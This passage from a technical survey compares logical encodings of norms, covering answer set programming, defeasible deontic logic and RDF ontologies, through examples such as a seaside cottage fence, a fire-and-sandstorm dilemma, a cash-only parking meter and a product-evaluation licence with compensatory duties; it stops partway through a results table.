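The first line lists the two actions, and the second records that whoever has a white fence has a fence. The weak constraints encode the ban and the colour rule. Both contain `not sea`, although the seaside rule mentions only the ban. Hatschka and colleagues explain that the colour rule needs the exception too, because otherwise a fence by the sea would have to be white. The contrary-to-duty template is triggered by any fence, even one that violates no norm, so the designer has to work out when a fence is a violation and write that into the rule by hand.

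| Situation | Best answer sets | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | One: a fence is forbidden | 0 |
| Inland, with a fence | One: a white fence is obligatory, and the fence is white | 1 |
| By the sea, with a fence | Two: the fence is white in one and not in the other, with no obligations or prohibitions | 0 |

Hatschka and colleagues report the two answer sets for the seaside cottage, and say that the other situations they tested came out as expected.

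The program selects sensible actions. Inland, an agent with a free choice builds no fence, which incurs no penalty at level 2, and an agent that already has a fence paints it white. If the colour rule were an exception to the ban, the inland agent with a free choice would build a white fence. That would incur no penalty at any level, whereas building no fence would still incur the level 1 penalty for having a prohibition in force.

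The program is much weaker as a compliance check. The core eliminates every set in which an agent does something forbidden, so the ban on fences cannot appear in the answer set of an inland owner who has one. That answer set contains `-F(fence)`, meaning that a fence is not forbidden, and so do both answer sets for the seaside cottage. Only the penalty distinguishes the violation from the exception. The result is stranger still for an inland owner whose fence is brown and has to stay brown. The core also eliminates sets with unfulfilled duties, so the duty to have a white fence cannot appear. Her answer set contains no duties and a penalty of 2.

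An auditor could read the penalties, but could not tell from the total which norms were broken when several share a level. The six templates do not include a rule that records the breach, though one such as `violated_ban :- Do(fence), not sea` would be simple to add.

### Plato's dilemma

The same feature of the core determines how the method handles conflicts. In Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues encode the duty to help the child in an emergency at level 3 and the duty to meet the friend at level 2, with a constraint that rules out doing both.

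The solver returns a single answer set, in which the woman ought to take her child to hospital. This obligation forces her to do so, which makes dinner impossible, so the core excludes an obligation to go to dinner. This answer set has a penalty of 1 at level 2, but the alternative would have a penalty of 1 at level 3.

Nearly everyone would agree with the decision. But the answer set also contains the statement that meeting the friend is not obligatory, because the program avoids a deontic explosion by removing the weaker duty. In W. D. Ross's terms, the promise is still a prima facie duty, which is why the woman should phone her friend. A programmer can use the contrary-to-duty template to add a rule that she ought to phone if she does not go to dinner. But the rule would also make her phone if the friend had cancelled, unless the programmer adds that exception by hand, as with the colour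 rule.

The programmer also has to rank the duties beforehand. In the procedure Hatschka and colleagues describe, the programmer lists which duties are more important than which others. Duties that outrank no others get level 2. Once those are set aside, duties that outrank none of the remaining ones get level 3, and so on. Within a level, weights let several small duties together count as much as a large one, so three duties of weight 1 balance one of weight 3. If two clashing duties have the same level and weight, the solver returns a separate answer set for each way of resolving the clash.

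As a result, any two duties can be compared, though Hatschka and colleagues concede that some systems of norms may contain duties that cannot be. They also report that programs can grow large. Even a ban on eating ghosts in the game Pac-Man took many weak constraints, because the programmer had to spell out which moves could lead to eating one. Duties to maintain a condition are awkward to encode for the same reason. For example, keeping a child dry requires keeping her indoors when it is about to rain, as well as not pouring water on her.

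### Norms as constraints that can be switched off

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, encode a norm as an ordinary constraint, without penalties or special symbols for obligation. The obligation to go becomes `:- not go`, which eliminates every answer set in which the agent does not go. They run the program on s(CASP), an ASP system that can also print the reasons for its conclusions.

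A violation would then leave no answer set at all, so they give each constraint an off switch. If c is a condition under which the obligation to do p can fail, they write:

```
c :- not p, not c.
```

When another rule or fact establishes c, the condition `not c` is false and the rule has no effect. When nothing else establishes c, p must be true to satisfy the rule, because otherwise c would follow from its own absence.

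Chisholm's case takes four lines:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

In the only answer set, Jones stays at home and does not tell his neighbours he is coming, which is the right advice. But the answer set does not record that he did anything wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a violated obligation is dropped, and compare this to what a person would do.

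They encode exceptions in the same way. In one of their examples, being served asparagus switches off the etiquette rule "don't eat with your fingers", just as staying at home switches off Jones's duty to go. In a cottage program of this kind, an inland fence and a seaside location would both switch off the ban, and the form of the rules would not show that only the inland fence is a violation.

The seaside rule raises another problem because it grants a permission. Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as `:- -p`, which eliminates any answer set in which p is definitely false. A permission to have a fence by the sea would therefore eliminate every answer set in which a seaside cottage definitely has no fence.

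A violation can still be represented if the programmer gives it a name. In the longest example, John has borrowed Smith's car and ought to return it, by noon and with the battery as full as he found it. The switches have names such as `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If John falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, s(CASP) reports `fail_to_return_by_noon` and traces it to the illness, which an auditor would find far more useful than a penalty of 1.

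But the program derives these markers from reasons for failing, not from the failure itself. If John is late because he forgot, no rule establishes `fail_to_return_by_noon`, so the constraint still applies and the program has no answer set. If he is broke, the rules establish that he failed to return the car with enough charge, even if he brings it back fully charged. Gupta and colleagues call these markers exceptions when they explain their test cases. It remains unclear whether a sick borrower has broken his obligation or was excused from it, which matters if Smith wants compensation.

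### Goals with a second-best alternative

An earlier paper, *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (Kowalski and Satoh, 2017), builds the possibility of violation into the norm. It represents "p is obligatory" as the goal "p or s", where s is a less than ideal situation that results if p is false. Models in which p is true are preferred to models in which s is true. For example, the rule that motorcyclists should wear helmets means that a rider either wears a helmet or risks consequences worse than the discomfort of wearing one.

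The method is a form of abductive logic programming, in which a program looks for assumptions that would make its goals true. The designer supplies the agent's beliefs, its goals, a list of assumptions it may make (including its own actions) and an ordering of the resulting models. The agent never breaks a goal, because each goal includes the alternative. A statement counts as obligatory when it is true in all the best models.

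For an inland cottage, the goals might be "there is no fence, or the view is spoiled" and "if there is a fence, it is white, or the view is ruined". Without a fence, the best models have an unspoiled view. Once there is a fence, every model has a spoiled view, and in the best ones the fence is white. By the sea, the first goal would not apply, so a fence would not spoil the view. The spoiled view records the violation in the model itself, whereas the answer sets of Hatschka and colleagues do not record it.

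The definition of "obligatory" is less satisfactory. If the fence is a fixed fact, it stands in all the best models, so taken literally the definition makes the fence obligatory, just as the dyadic operator made it obligatory for Jones to stay at home. Hatschka and colleagues also object that the preferences depend heavily on extra symbols like s, which need careful handling, and that there is no systematic method for ordering the models. They suggest that their own procedure for assigning levels could provide one.

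### Separating the best from the normal

Parent returns to preference orderings on possible worlds, which handle contrary-to-duty rules well but exceptions badly. The philosopher John Horty had used the asparagus rules to show why exceptions are a problem. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and people do eat with their fingers in the best worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. The logic therefore implies that nobody ought to be served asparagus, merely because it is an exception to the rule against eating with fingers.

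Parent's solution is to rank worlds twice, once by how well they comply with the norms and once by how normal they are. The designer supplies statements about what is normal, for instance that people are not normally served asparagus. The method also needs a test for when one rule overrides another. A rule overrides a more general one if:

- their conclusions cannot both be true;
- its condition is more specific;
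- its condition is compatible with the general rule's conclusion.

In 1995, Tan and van der Torre proposed a compatibility requirement that separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules. The colour rule applies when there is a fence, which is incompatible with the ban's requirement that there be no fence. It therefore cannot override the ban, and a white fence inland is still a violation. Being served asparagus is compatible with not eating with one's fingers, so the asparagus rule overrides the general one.

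A world violates a norm if the norm's condition is true, its conclusion is false and no overriding rule applies. One world is at least as good as another if it violates no norm that the other complies with. Eating asparagus by hand violates no norm, so it is as good as having no asparagus and keeping one's fingers clean, which removes the reason for forbidding asparagus.

The second ranking, by normality, preserves the general rule against eating with one's fingers even if a world in which someone eats by hand is among the best. To decide whether B is obligatory given A, Parent compares only the most normal worlds in which A and B are true with the most normal worlds in which A is true and B is false. The most normal worlds have no asparagus, and eating by hand in them is a violation. The general rule therefore holds, as does the rule for asparagus. A separate rule about putting a napkin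 on one's lap still applies when there is asparagus on the table.

This account passes the test that the ASP encodings fail. Whether a fence is forbidden depends on the rankings, not on whether the fence exists, so an inland owner's fence violates the ban without cancelling it. The drawback is that the designer must specify what is normal as well as what is required. On an island where most cottages overlook the sea, she could not truthfully say that cottages are normally inland, but she could still derive the ban for inland cottages by making "inland" part of the condition.

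The test for overriding also depends on how a rule is worded. It uses background knowledge to compare two conclusions, but not to check whether a condition is compatible with a conclusion. Suppose the colour rule began "if there are pickets round the cottage", with a separate statement that pickets are a fence. Because the compatibility check doesn't use that statement, "there are pickets" would be compatible with "there is no fence". The rule would then count as an exception, and pickets would no longer violate the ban.

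The theory cannot yet represent the seaside rule as Prakken and Sergot wrote it, because it covers only exceptions that impose a contrary obligation, like the duty to eat asparagus by hand, and the seaside rule only permits a fence. Parent's topics for future work include permissions that act as exceptions, priorities between obligations, and a computer implementation.

In Plato's dilemma, if the duty to help the child has the condition "there is an emergency" and the dinner promise has no condition, the theory treats the duty to the child as more specific, so it overrides the promise. The woman who goes to the hospital then violates nothing, and missing dinner counts as an exception. Hatschka and colleagues describe the same choice as a violation of the promise. The rules alone do not determine which description is right, but only a violation would entitle the friend to an apology.

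## Fire inside, sandstorm outside, and two duties that cannot both be met

In Plato's dilemma, the programmer could rank the child's emergency above the dinner, but some conflicts allow no such ranking. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) describes a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. The fire makes it obligatory to leave, the sandstorm makes it obligatory not to leave, and neither duty is stronger. Anyone in the building violates one of the duties whether they leave or stay.

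They call this a conflict, as opposed to a contradiction. A contradiction cannot be true, as with "Yoof is a dog and Yoof is a cat" if no dog is a cat. But people often violate norms, and it is logically possible for someone to be in a situation where they must violate one of two. SDL turns every such case into a contradiction, so Robaldo and Pozzato consider it inadequate for reasoning about norms.

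A conflict still needs attention because legislators may want to amend the rules, and because it would be unfair to punish someone for a violation she could not avoid. A program should therefore keep both duties, avoid deriving absurd conclusions from them, and report that they conflict.

### Testing a rulebook for conflicts

It is not obvious that a rulebook containing these two norms is at fault. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider several tests for whether a set of norms is coherent. These three give different results:

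- **Some situation is free of conflict.** The building's rulebook passes, because nothing conflicts on a day without fires or storms. But a rulebook that said "if there is a fire, leave" and "if there is a fire, do not leave" would also pass.
- **Each condition mentioned in a norm is free of conflict by itself.** This test catches the absurd rulebook. The building's rulebook still passes, since a fire alone requires only leaving and a sandstorm alone requires only staying.
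- **Every consistent combination of those conditions is free of conflict.** The building's rulebook fails, because a fire and a sandstorm can happen together.

They leave open which test is right. The last test is the most useful for a robot that may meet any combination of circumstances, but it also flags conflicts that may never arise in practice.

### Maximal consistent sets of norms

Bas van Fraassen wondered in 1973 whether a logic of "ought" statements could handle conflicts by itself, or whether it would also need to refer to the underlying commands. John Horty later developed van Fraassen's approach with methods from nonmonotonic reasoning. Pigozzi and van der Torre present a version in input/output logic, which treats norms as pairs of condition and obligation and does not give them truth values. It works as follows:

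1. List the norms and the facts that nobody can change.
2. Find every maximal consistent set of norms. The obligations from such a set are consistent with each other and with the facts, and no further norm can join the set without spoiling this.
3. Derive the obligations that follow from each set.
4. Count something as obligatory if at least one set requires it, or, more cautiously, only if every set requires it.

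Suppose the building has a third norm, that anyone who finds a fire ought to sound the alarm. There are then two maximal sets. One contains the duties to leave and to sound the alarm, and the other contains the duties to stay and to sound the alarm.

If a duty only has to appear in one set, a person ought to leave, ought to stay and ought to sound the alarm. No set requires both leaving and staying, so the method never derives a duty to do both, and the deontic explosion does not occur.

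If a conclusion must follow from every set, the only useful one is that the person ought to sound the alarm. It also follows from every set that she ought to leave or stay, but she will do one or the other anyway. An either-or obligation can be informative when there are more than two options. If the fire norm required going to the yard and the storm norm required going to the cellar, every set would require going to one or the other, which would rule out waiting in the corridor.

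Horty used another example to show why a logic should not simply stop combining duties. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight in the army. He evidently ought to perform alternative service, but this follows only from the two duties together. Because the duties are compatible, they belong to the same maximal set, and the method derives the conclusion.

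The method drops a duty when the facts already rule it out, which is the drowning problem again. If the exit has jammed, nobody can leave, so no maximal set contains the duty to leave. The output is then that people ought to stay, with no sign that the fire norm applied.

### Weakening the rules of inference

Other logics handle conflicting duties by restricting the steps of a proof. Van Fraassen's proposal to combine only consistent duties was not enough, because an obligation to do A could first be weakened to an obligation to do "A or B". *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) allows both combining and weakening but fixes their order. In the first phase a reasoner may combine consistent duties, and in the second it may weaken the results but no longer combine them.

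This order gives the right answer for Smith. His duties combine into "perform alternative service and do not fight", which then weakens to "perform alternative service". In the building, someone might weaken "leave" to "leave or smash the windows", but the fixed order stops them from then combining that with "do not leave" to get a duty to smash the windows.

Van der Torre and Tan use the same idea for the gentle murderer. The reasoner may weaken "Smith ought not to kill" to "Smith ought not to kill gently", but may not then apply the weakened duty to the case in which Smith does kill. The weakened duty therefore never clashes with his duty to kill gently.

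The logician Lou Goble questioned the rationale for this order. The order works in the examples, but van der Torre and Tan do not seem to explain how it relates to the nature of a conflict.

Goble set three requirements of his own. A logic should treat conflicts as consistent, it should avoid the deontic explosion, and it should account for convincing arguments such as the one about Smith. According to Robaldo and Pozzato, his 2013 survey covers twelve logics with revised axioms, and only one of them, called BDL, meets all three requirements, along with a slight variant of it. BDL has four principles:

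- If "A and B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory.
- If A and B are each obligatory, then "A and B" is obligatory.
- If "A or B" is obligatory and "not B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory.
- If A and B are equivalent in a stricter sense than the usual one, then A is obligatory exactly when B is.

The third principle settles Smith's case directly. In the building, the second principle gives an obligation to leave and not leave. In classical logic, "leave and not leave" is equivalent to "leave and not leave and smash the windows", because both are always false. BDL uses a stricter kind of equivalence, so one can't be substituted for the other. With that substitution, the first principle would yield a duty to smash the windows.

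BDL also cannot allow the step from "leave" to "leave or smash the windows", since the third principle would then produce the same absurd duty. Blocking that step removes Ross's paradox as well. The drawback is an obligation to leave and not leave, which nobody can fulfil. Robaldo and Pozzato accept this because they reject the axiom that whatever is obligatory is possible.

| Method | Duties about leaving | What it gives up |
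|---|---|---|
| At least one maximal set | To leave; to stay | Combining duties from different sets |
| Every maximal set | Neither | Any trace of the conflicting duties |
| Two-phase logic | To leave; to stay | Combining duties after weakening them |
| BDL | To leave; to stay; to do both | The step from "A" to "A or B" |

Paraconsistent logics give up the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Most do this by dropping the inference from "A or B" and "not B" to A, which makes it hard to derive the right conclusion about Smith.

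### Reporting a conflict

Robaldo and Pozzato object that nearly all the logics in Goble's survey tolerate a conflict without flagging it. In those logics, "she ought to leave and she ought not to leave" is a consistent formula, and nothing distinguishes it from "she ought to leave and she ought to sound the alarm".

The exception is adaptive deontic logic. It consists of a basic logic, a list of the kinds of formula it treats as abnormal, and a strategy for handling them. For norms, a formula is abnormal if it makes something and its opposite both obligatory. The reasoner draws its usual conclusions until it derives an abnormal formula, and the strategy then blocks the steps that would lead to explosion. In the building, the strategy might stop the reasoner from combining the duties about leaving but let it keep using the duty to sound the alarm. The reasoner may have to withdraw earlier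 conclusions when it finds a conflict.

This gives a record of conflicts, but the adaptive logics that Robaldo and Pozzato discuss record only conflicts between obligations, and use the record only to block inferences. Robaldo and Pozzato would like a program to reason further from the record, for example by proposing amendments to the law. They know of no implementation of any logic in Goble's survey.

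A programmer could add a simple conflict flag to most of these logics by searching the output for an obligation and its exact opposite. But the search would miss a conflict between "pay in cash" and "pay by card", because finding it requires knowing that one payment cannot be both.

### Facts as a graph

To represent such details, Robaldo and Pozzato use RDF (Resource Description Framework), a web standard for storing facts as a graph. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a property and an object. A small graph for the building might look like this:

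```
:john      :isIn       :building .
:building  :hasDanger  :fire .
:outside   :hasDanger  :sandstorm .
```

John, the building and the fire are points in the graph, and each triple is an arrow between two points. Anyone can add triples from another source, such as a council's published list of parking meters.

RDF follows the open world assumption, so the truth of a missing triple is unknown rather than false. If the graph contains no triple about John's age, we can't infer anything about how old he is. Default negation in ASP, by contrast, allows conclusions from missing information.

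SPARQL is the standard query language for RDF. A query describes a pattern in which names beginning with a question mark are variables, and the system finds everything in the graph that fits. A query can also add triples, so it can serve as a rule. A simplified rule for the fire norm could read:

```
CONSTRUCT { [ a :Leave, :Obligatory ; :has-agent ?x ] }
WHERE { ?x :isIn :building . :building :hasDanger :fire .
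        FILTER NOT EXISTS
          { ?e a :Leave, :Obligatory ; :has-agent ?x } }
```

The `WHERE` part finds everyone in a burning building. The `CONSTRUCT` part adds an obligatory act of leaving for each of them. The word `a` in the query means "is a". Robaldo and Pozzato wrote a small program that applies such rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. The last two lines of the query prevent an endless loop, since without them the program would add another obligatory act of leaving for John in every round.

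### Actions as objects

In this rule, the act of leaving is an object in the graph, just like John. Robaldo and Pozzato take this idea from the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs. An act has a type, such as leaving or paying, and properties that record who does it, to whom, with what and so on. It also has a status, which records whether it really takes place or is only obligatory or permitted.

RDF has no built-in way to express "not", so the ontology (a shared vocabulary with rules for using it) represents a negative fact as a statement about a triple. To record that John may not leave, the program creates an object that stands for the triple "John's leaving is permitted" and labels it false.

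For the fire and the sandstorm, the rules then produce a conflict in three steps:

1. Leaving is obligatory, so it is permitted.
2. Staying is obligatory, so leaving is not permitted.
3. Leaving is both permitted and not permitted, so the program links those two statements with the property `is-in-conflict-with`.

The same steps produce a corresponding conflict about staying. Both conflicts are now facts in the graph, so another program can look them up or use them in further rules.

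Robaldo and Pozzato reject axiom D, which says that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited, but the principles behind steps 1 and 2 together imply it. Further conclusions follow from their other rules: that leaving is not obligatory, and even that it is optional. The contradiction does not spread to unrelated acts, because no rule derives "leave or smash the windows" from "leave". Still, a program that queries this graph about whether John may leave will find both yes and no, so it should check for conflicts before relying on either answer.

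### Violations, prohibitions and permissions

The ontology also records violations. John violates a prohibition on paying in cash if an action that really takes place has the same type (paying), agent (John) and instrument (cash), whatever the amount. Similarly, he complies with an obligation to pay £3 by making any payment of that amount, in cash or by card.

Failing to fulfil an obligation is harder to detect. Under the open world assumption, if the graph contains no payment by John, it is unknown whether he paid. Robaldo and Pozzato suggest that an extra rule could treat an obligation as violated unless there is evidence of compliance, as the law does when it puts the burden of proof on the person concerned. For prohibitions, the presumption of innocence would support a rule that assumes compliance unless there is evidence of a violation. They have not implemented either rule.

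A permission can also conflict with a prohibition. Suppose one norm permits John to leave and another prohibits it. If he stays, he violates nothing, because a permission does not require him to use it. If he leaves, he violates the prohibition. Some legal theorists call such a conflict unilateral for this reason. The ontology treats it like any other conflict. Its rule looks for a permitted act that is at least as specific as a prohibited one:

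| First norm | Second norm | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| John must pay £3 | John must not pay in cash | No, he can pay by card |
| John must pay £3 in cash | John must not pay in cash | Yes |
| John may pay £3 in cash | John must not pay in cash | Yes |

The rule also covers obligations to pay in cash and to pay by card, once the designer has stated that one payment cannot be both. The program treats the two norms as applying to the same payment unless the graph specifies otherwise. If John must pay his rent in cash and his taxes by card, but nobody has recorded what the payments are for, the program will report a conflict that does not exist.

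The ontology also raises false alarms because it has no priorities or exceptions. For a cottage by the sea, it would report a conflict between the ban on fences and the permission to have one, although the permission was meant as an exception to the ban. Robaldo and Pozzato left such cases out because they wanted to study conflicts in which neither norm prevails.

The ontology also finds conflicts only for particular people. If nobody is in the building, the rules about fires and sandstorms apply to no one. Legislators who wanted to test a draft law would have to invent every relevant combination of people and circumstances. The ontology does not yet represent time either, so Robaldo and Pozzato do not consider it ready for checking compliance with real legislation.

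### The parking meter that only takes cash

Sometimes a norm conflicts with the facts of a situation. In Robaldo and Pozzato's example, anyone who parks in a parking spot must pay £3 at its meter, and the meter in Sketty accepts only cash. Now suppose the government, to combat corruption, prohibits cash payments. John has parked there, so he can obey the prohibition only by not paying.

The Sketty meter accepts only cash, so the designer enters as a necessity that every payment there is in cash. Whatever is necessary is true, so the program infers that a payment by John at that meter is in cash. If John has actually paid, he has violated the prohibition, but if he is only obliged to pay, his obligation conflicts with it.

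In both cases, another rule uses the property `is-necessarily-violated-by` to link the prohibition to the meter's limitation, so an official can see that the meter caused the problem. Robaldo and Pozzato conclude that John should not be punished whichever norm he breaks. That is fair if he had no choice about parking there, but a driver who knew about the meter could have parked somewhere else, and the rules do not cover that possibility.

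Goble defines a conflict as a case where an agent ought to do several things and can do each one, but not all of them. Robaldo and Pozzato regard this as a special case of how norms interact with facts about what is possible. In Sketty, anyone who pays faces a prohibition that is impossible to obey, even without a second norm.

The example also shows why a program should distinguish conflicts from contradictions. Suppose John claims that he paid by card in Sketty. The program infers that he paid in cash and therefore not by card, which contradicts his claim. Changing the law would not resolve the contradiction, because either John is lying or the database is wrong about the meter. The official should check the facts instead.

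### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

Philosophers disagree about whether any conflict is truly irresolvable. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe two positions.

On one view, conflicts between norms are everywhere. For instance, American anti-terror laws required the SWIFT money transfer system to disclose information about its customers, while European law required it to keep that information confidential. A more general argument for this view is that two norms can never conflict only if, whenever both apply, obeying one of them guarantees obeying the other, and it would be absurd to assume this about every pair of norms.

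Those who disagree argue that norms are meant to direct people, and that two instructions nobody can follow together give no direction, so calling both of them obligations misuses the word. They expect a closer look to show that one "ought" is moral and the other legal, or that one has priority. They might say that the story of the fire and the sandstorm leaves out how severe each one is, and that a full account would settle which duty prevails.

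However, a complete ranking is hard to defend. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance against the German occupation. These duties may not be comparable. In another example, someone has identical obligations to twins but can fulfil only one of them. These duties are comparable but equal, so ranking them doesn't determine which one to fulfil.

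A defender could reply that the real duty in the second example is to help one twin or the other, which anyone can do. The method of maximal sets gives the same result when every set must agree. But this duty does not explain why the agent might owe the other twin an apology or compensation. To account for that, the program has to keep a record of the duty the agent did not fulfil.

An engineer can avoid choosing between the conflicting duties by having the program list the duties required by at least one maximal set and, separately, those required by every maximal set. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the first list corresponds to prima facie duties and the second to duties proper.

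### Acting on an unresolved conflict

An agent can start with the duties that every maximal set requires. For example, a robot in the burning building should sound the alarm, whatever it does next.

For the rest, the agent can choose one maximal set and comply with all of it. If no norm has priority, the agent is free to choose between these sets, but some options are still worse than others. If the alternatives were the yard and the cellar, a robot that stopped in the corridor would violate both norms when it could have complied with one. To choose between the sets, the agent needs information the norms do not contain, such as an estimate of how fast the fire is spreading or the designer's default.

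The agent should also record the two norms, the facts that made them conflict and the option it chose. The operator can then amend the norms, and an auditor can see that some violation was unavoidable. The record can also trigger contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to tell the fire brigade who is still inside.

If there is time, the agent can ask a person to decide. But waiting for an answer may itself violate a norm. A delivery robot that stops on a narrow pavement to consult its operator still blocks the wheelchair user, so the operator needs to choose a default in advance.

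## A product-evaluation licence with exceptions and compensation

The fire and the sandstorm created duties with no order of priority, but the drafters of a contract usually intend one. They may also state how a party can make up for a breach. The licence that Governatori, Idelberger and colleagues (2018), in *On legal contracts, imperative and declarative smart contracts, and blockchain systems*, use as an example has both features. Its five articles are, in substance:

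1. The licensee has a licence to evaluate the product.
2. The licensee must not publish the results unless the licensor has approved this beforehand. A licensee who publishes without approval has 24 hours to remove the material.
3. The licensee must not publish comments on the evaluation, unless it is permitted to publish the results.
4. If someone commissions the licensee to carry out an independent evaluation, the licensee must publish the results.
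5. The licence ends automatically if the licensee breaches the agreement.

*Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice* (Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same five articles. *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2023) compares six reasoning programs on a simplified version that omits Article 5, the 24-hour deadline and the requirement that approval come first.

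The duty to remove the results is a compensatory obligation, meaning a contrary-to-duty obligation that makes up for the violation when fulfilled. Jones's duty to keep quiet in Chisholm's example is not compensatory, since his silence does not help the neighbours. Both 2018 papers encode the licence in versions of defeasible deontic logic (DDL), a rule language with obligations, permissions and explicit priorities.

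### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in defeasible logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out. Facts are indisputable statements, for instance that the licensee published the results. The superiority relation is an explicit list of which rule prevails over which when two rules conflict. There are three kinds of rule:

- **Strict rules** have conclusions that hold whenever their conditions do. For example, a tweet about the evaluation is a comment on it.
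- **Defeasible rules** have conclusions that normally follow from their conditions, but the program withdraws them when a stronger conflicting rule applies.
- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but never support one.

DDL labels each rule to show whether it produces an obligation (O) or a permission (P). *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a customer who places an order and so ought to pay, written `order ⇒O pay`. If the vendor already owes the customer the same amount, another rule, `order, creditor ⇒P ¬pay`, permits the customer not to pay. A defeater could exempt premium customers from a seven-day payment deadline without requiring anything else of them.

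A rule is applicable once the program has proved all its conditions. The program discards a rule once it has established that one of the conditions has no proof. To prove a conclusion defeasibly, it does the following:

1. Find an applicable rule for the conclusion.
2. Check that the facts and strict rules do not already establish the opposite.
3. Find every rule against the conclusion, including defeaters. For an obligation, this includes rules that permit the contrary.
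4. For each opposing rule, either discard it or find an applicable rule on the conclusion's own side that is stronger.

The stronger rule in step 4 need not be the one from step 1, so several rules for the same conclusion can defeat different opposing rules. The tag `+∂` marks a conclusion that has a defeasible proof, and `−∂` marks one that the program has shown to have none. The tags `+Δ` and `−Δ` do the same for proofs that use only facts and strict rules.

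If two applicable rules conflict and neither is listed as stronger, the program derives neither conclusion. In the burning building, it would derive neither a duty to leave nor a duty to stay. This avoids the deontic explosion, but the list of obligations doesn't show that there was a conflict.

DDL keeps violated obligations. "The licensee ought not to publish" and "the licensee published" are compatible, so the prohibition stays in the output after the breach. This avoids the drowning problem that affected several of the ASP encodings.

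### Strong and weak permission

An action is weakly permitted if the program cannot derive a prohibition on it. It is strongly permitted if an explicit norm permits it.

Weak permission can arise by accident. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues describe a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. If the rules are not ranked, the program derives neither duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. The ambulance driver then has permission to enter only because the drafters forgot to rank the rules. Governatori and Mullins note that defeasible deontic logics differ on whether permissions can be derived from conflicting norms.

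A strong permission needs its own kind of rule. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If a programmer wrote the exception as a stronger obligation rule, every driver who reached the sign would have to make a U-turn. A defeater or a permission rule blocks the ban without creating a duty. Two permissions never conflict, since a driver can be permitted to turn and also permitted to go straight on.

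This is enough to represent the seaside cottage, which Parent's theory could not do. If a rule permitting a fence by the sea ranks above the ban, it removes the ban there and leaves it in force inland.

### The compensation operator

The operator ⊗ puts duties in order. In the rule `x ⇒O b1 ⊗ b2`, the duty b1 takes effect when x is true, and b2 takes effect when the agent violates b1. A rule can list more duties, each taking effect when the agent violates the one before it.

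If an exception prevents b1 from taking effect, b2 does not take effect either. In the cottage program of Hatschka and colleagues, the programmer had to add the seaside exception to the colour rule by hand, which a chain makes unnecessary.

The operator also changes what counts as compliance. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues consider a contract under which a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that pay 5% interest, or failing that pay 10%. Written as three separate rules, the contract would be in breach if the customer paid late with 10% interest, because she violated the first two. They write it as one rule instead:

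```
invoice ⇒O payWithin7Days ⊗ pay5%Interest ⊗ pay10%Interest
```

The customer who pays 10% now complies with the rule, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. This gives three possible verdicts on a chain:

- **Full compliance:** the agent fulfils the first duty.
- **Compensated violation:** the agent violates the first duty but fulfils a later one.
- **Uncompensated violation:** the agent violates every duty in the chain.

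A legal text does not always make clear whether a later duty makes up for a breach or merely punishes it. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues join the prohibition and the penalty with ⊗, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty complies with the encoded rule. But the legislators probably did not mean the penalty as a price for lending without a licence, and the same section also provides for up to two years in prison, which the encoding leaves out. *Taking stock of available technologies for compliance checking on first-order knowledge* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats the fine for parking on a pavement as compensation.

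An agent that only had to remain compliant could then park on the pavement whenever it could afford the fine. A designer can prevent this by writing the fine as a separate rule, so that paying it does not cancel the violation. The colour rule for cottage fences needs to be separate for the same reason.

### The licence in three situations

Governatori, Idelberger and colleagues encode the licence in nine rules. In the version below, `Forb`, `Perm` and `Obl` stand for prohibition, permission and obligation, and ⊗ replaces their keyword for compensation:

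```
Art1.0: => [Forb] use
Art1.1: hasLicence => [Perm] use
Art2.1: => [Forb] publish ⊗ [Obl] remove
Art2.2: hasLicence, hasApproval => [Perm] publish
Art3.1: => [Forb] comment
Art3.2: [Perm] publish => [Perm] comment
Art4.0: hasLicence, isCommissioned => [Obl] publish
Art5.1: violation => [Forb] use
Art5.2: violation => [Forb] publish

Art5.2 > Art4.0    Art5.1 > Art1.1    Art1.1 > Art1.0
Art3.2 > Art3.1    Art2.2 > Art2.1
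```

Three of the prohibitions have no conditions, so they apply unless something overrides them. The permission to comment depends on the permission to publish, as Article 3 requires.

**The licensee publishes without approval and removes the results within 24 hours.** Art2.2 would permit publication, but the program discards it because there is no approval. It also discards Art4.0, because nobody commissioned the evaluation. No other rule conflicts with the prohibition on publishing, so it applies, and the licensee violates it by publishing. The violation triggers the duty to remove the results, which the licensee fulfils. Governatori, Idelberger and colleagues conclude that the licence probably still holds.

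If the licensee publishes without approval and then tweets about the evaluation, the tweet violates Art3.1, because a licensee who has no permission to publish has no permission to comment either. Art3.1 has no second duty that would compensate for the violation, so the licence ends even if the licensee deletes the tweet. In the proof, Art1.1 permits use and is stronger than the general prohibition in Art1.0, but Art5.1 is stronger than Art1.1, so use is prohibited.

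**The licensee obtains approval, then publishes and tweets.** Art2.2 prevails over Art2.1, so publication is permitted. Art3.2 then permits the tweet. The prohibition on publishing is not in force, so the licensee has no duty to remove anything.

| Situation | Publishing | Commenting | Removing | Using the product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
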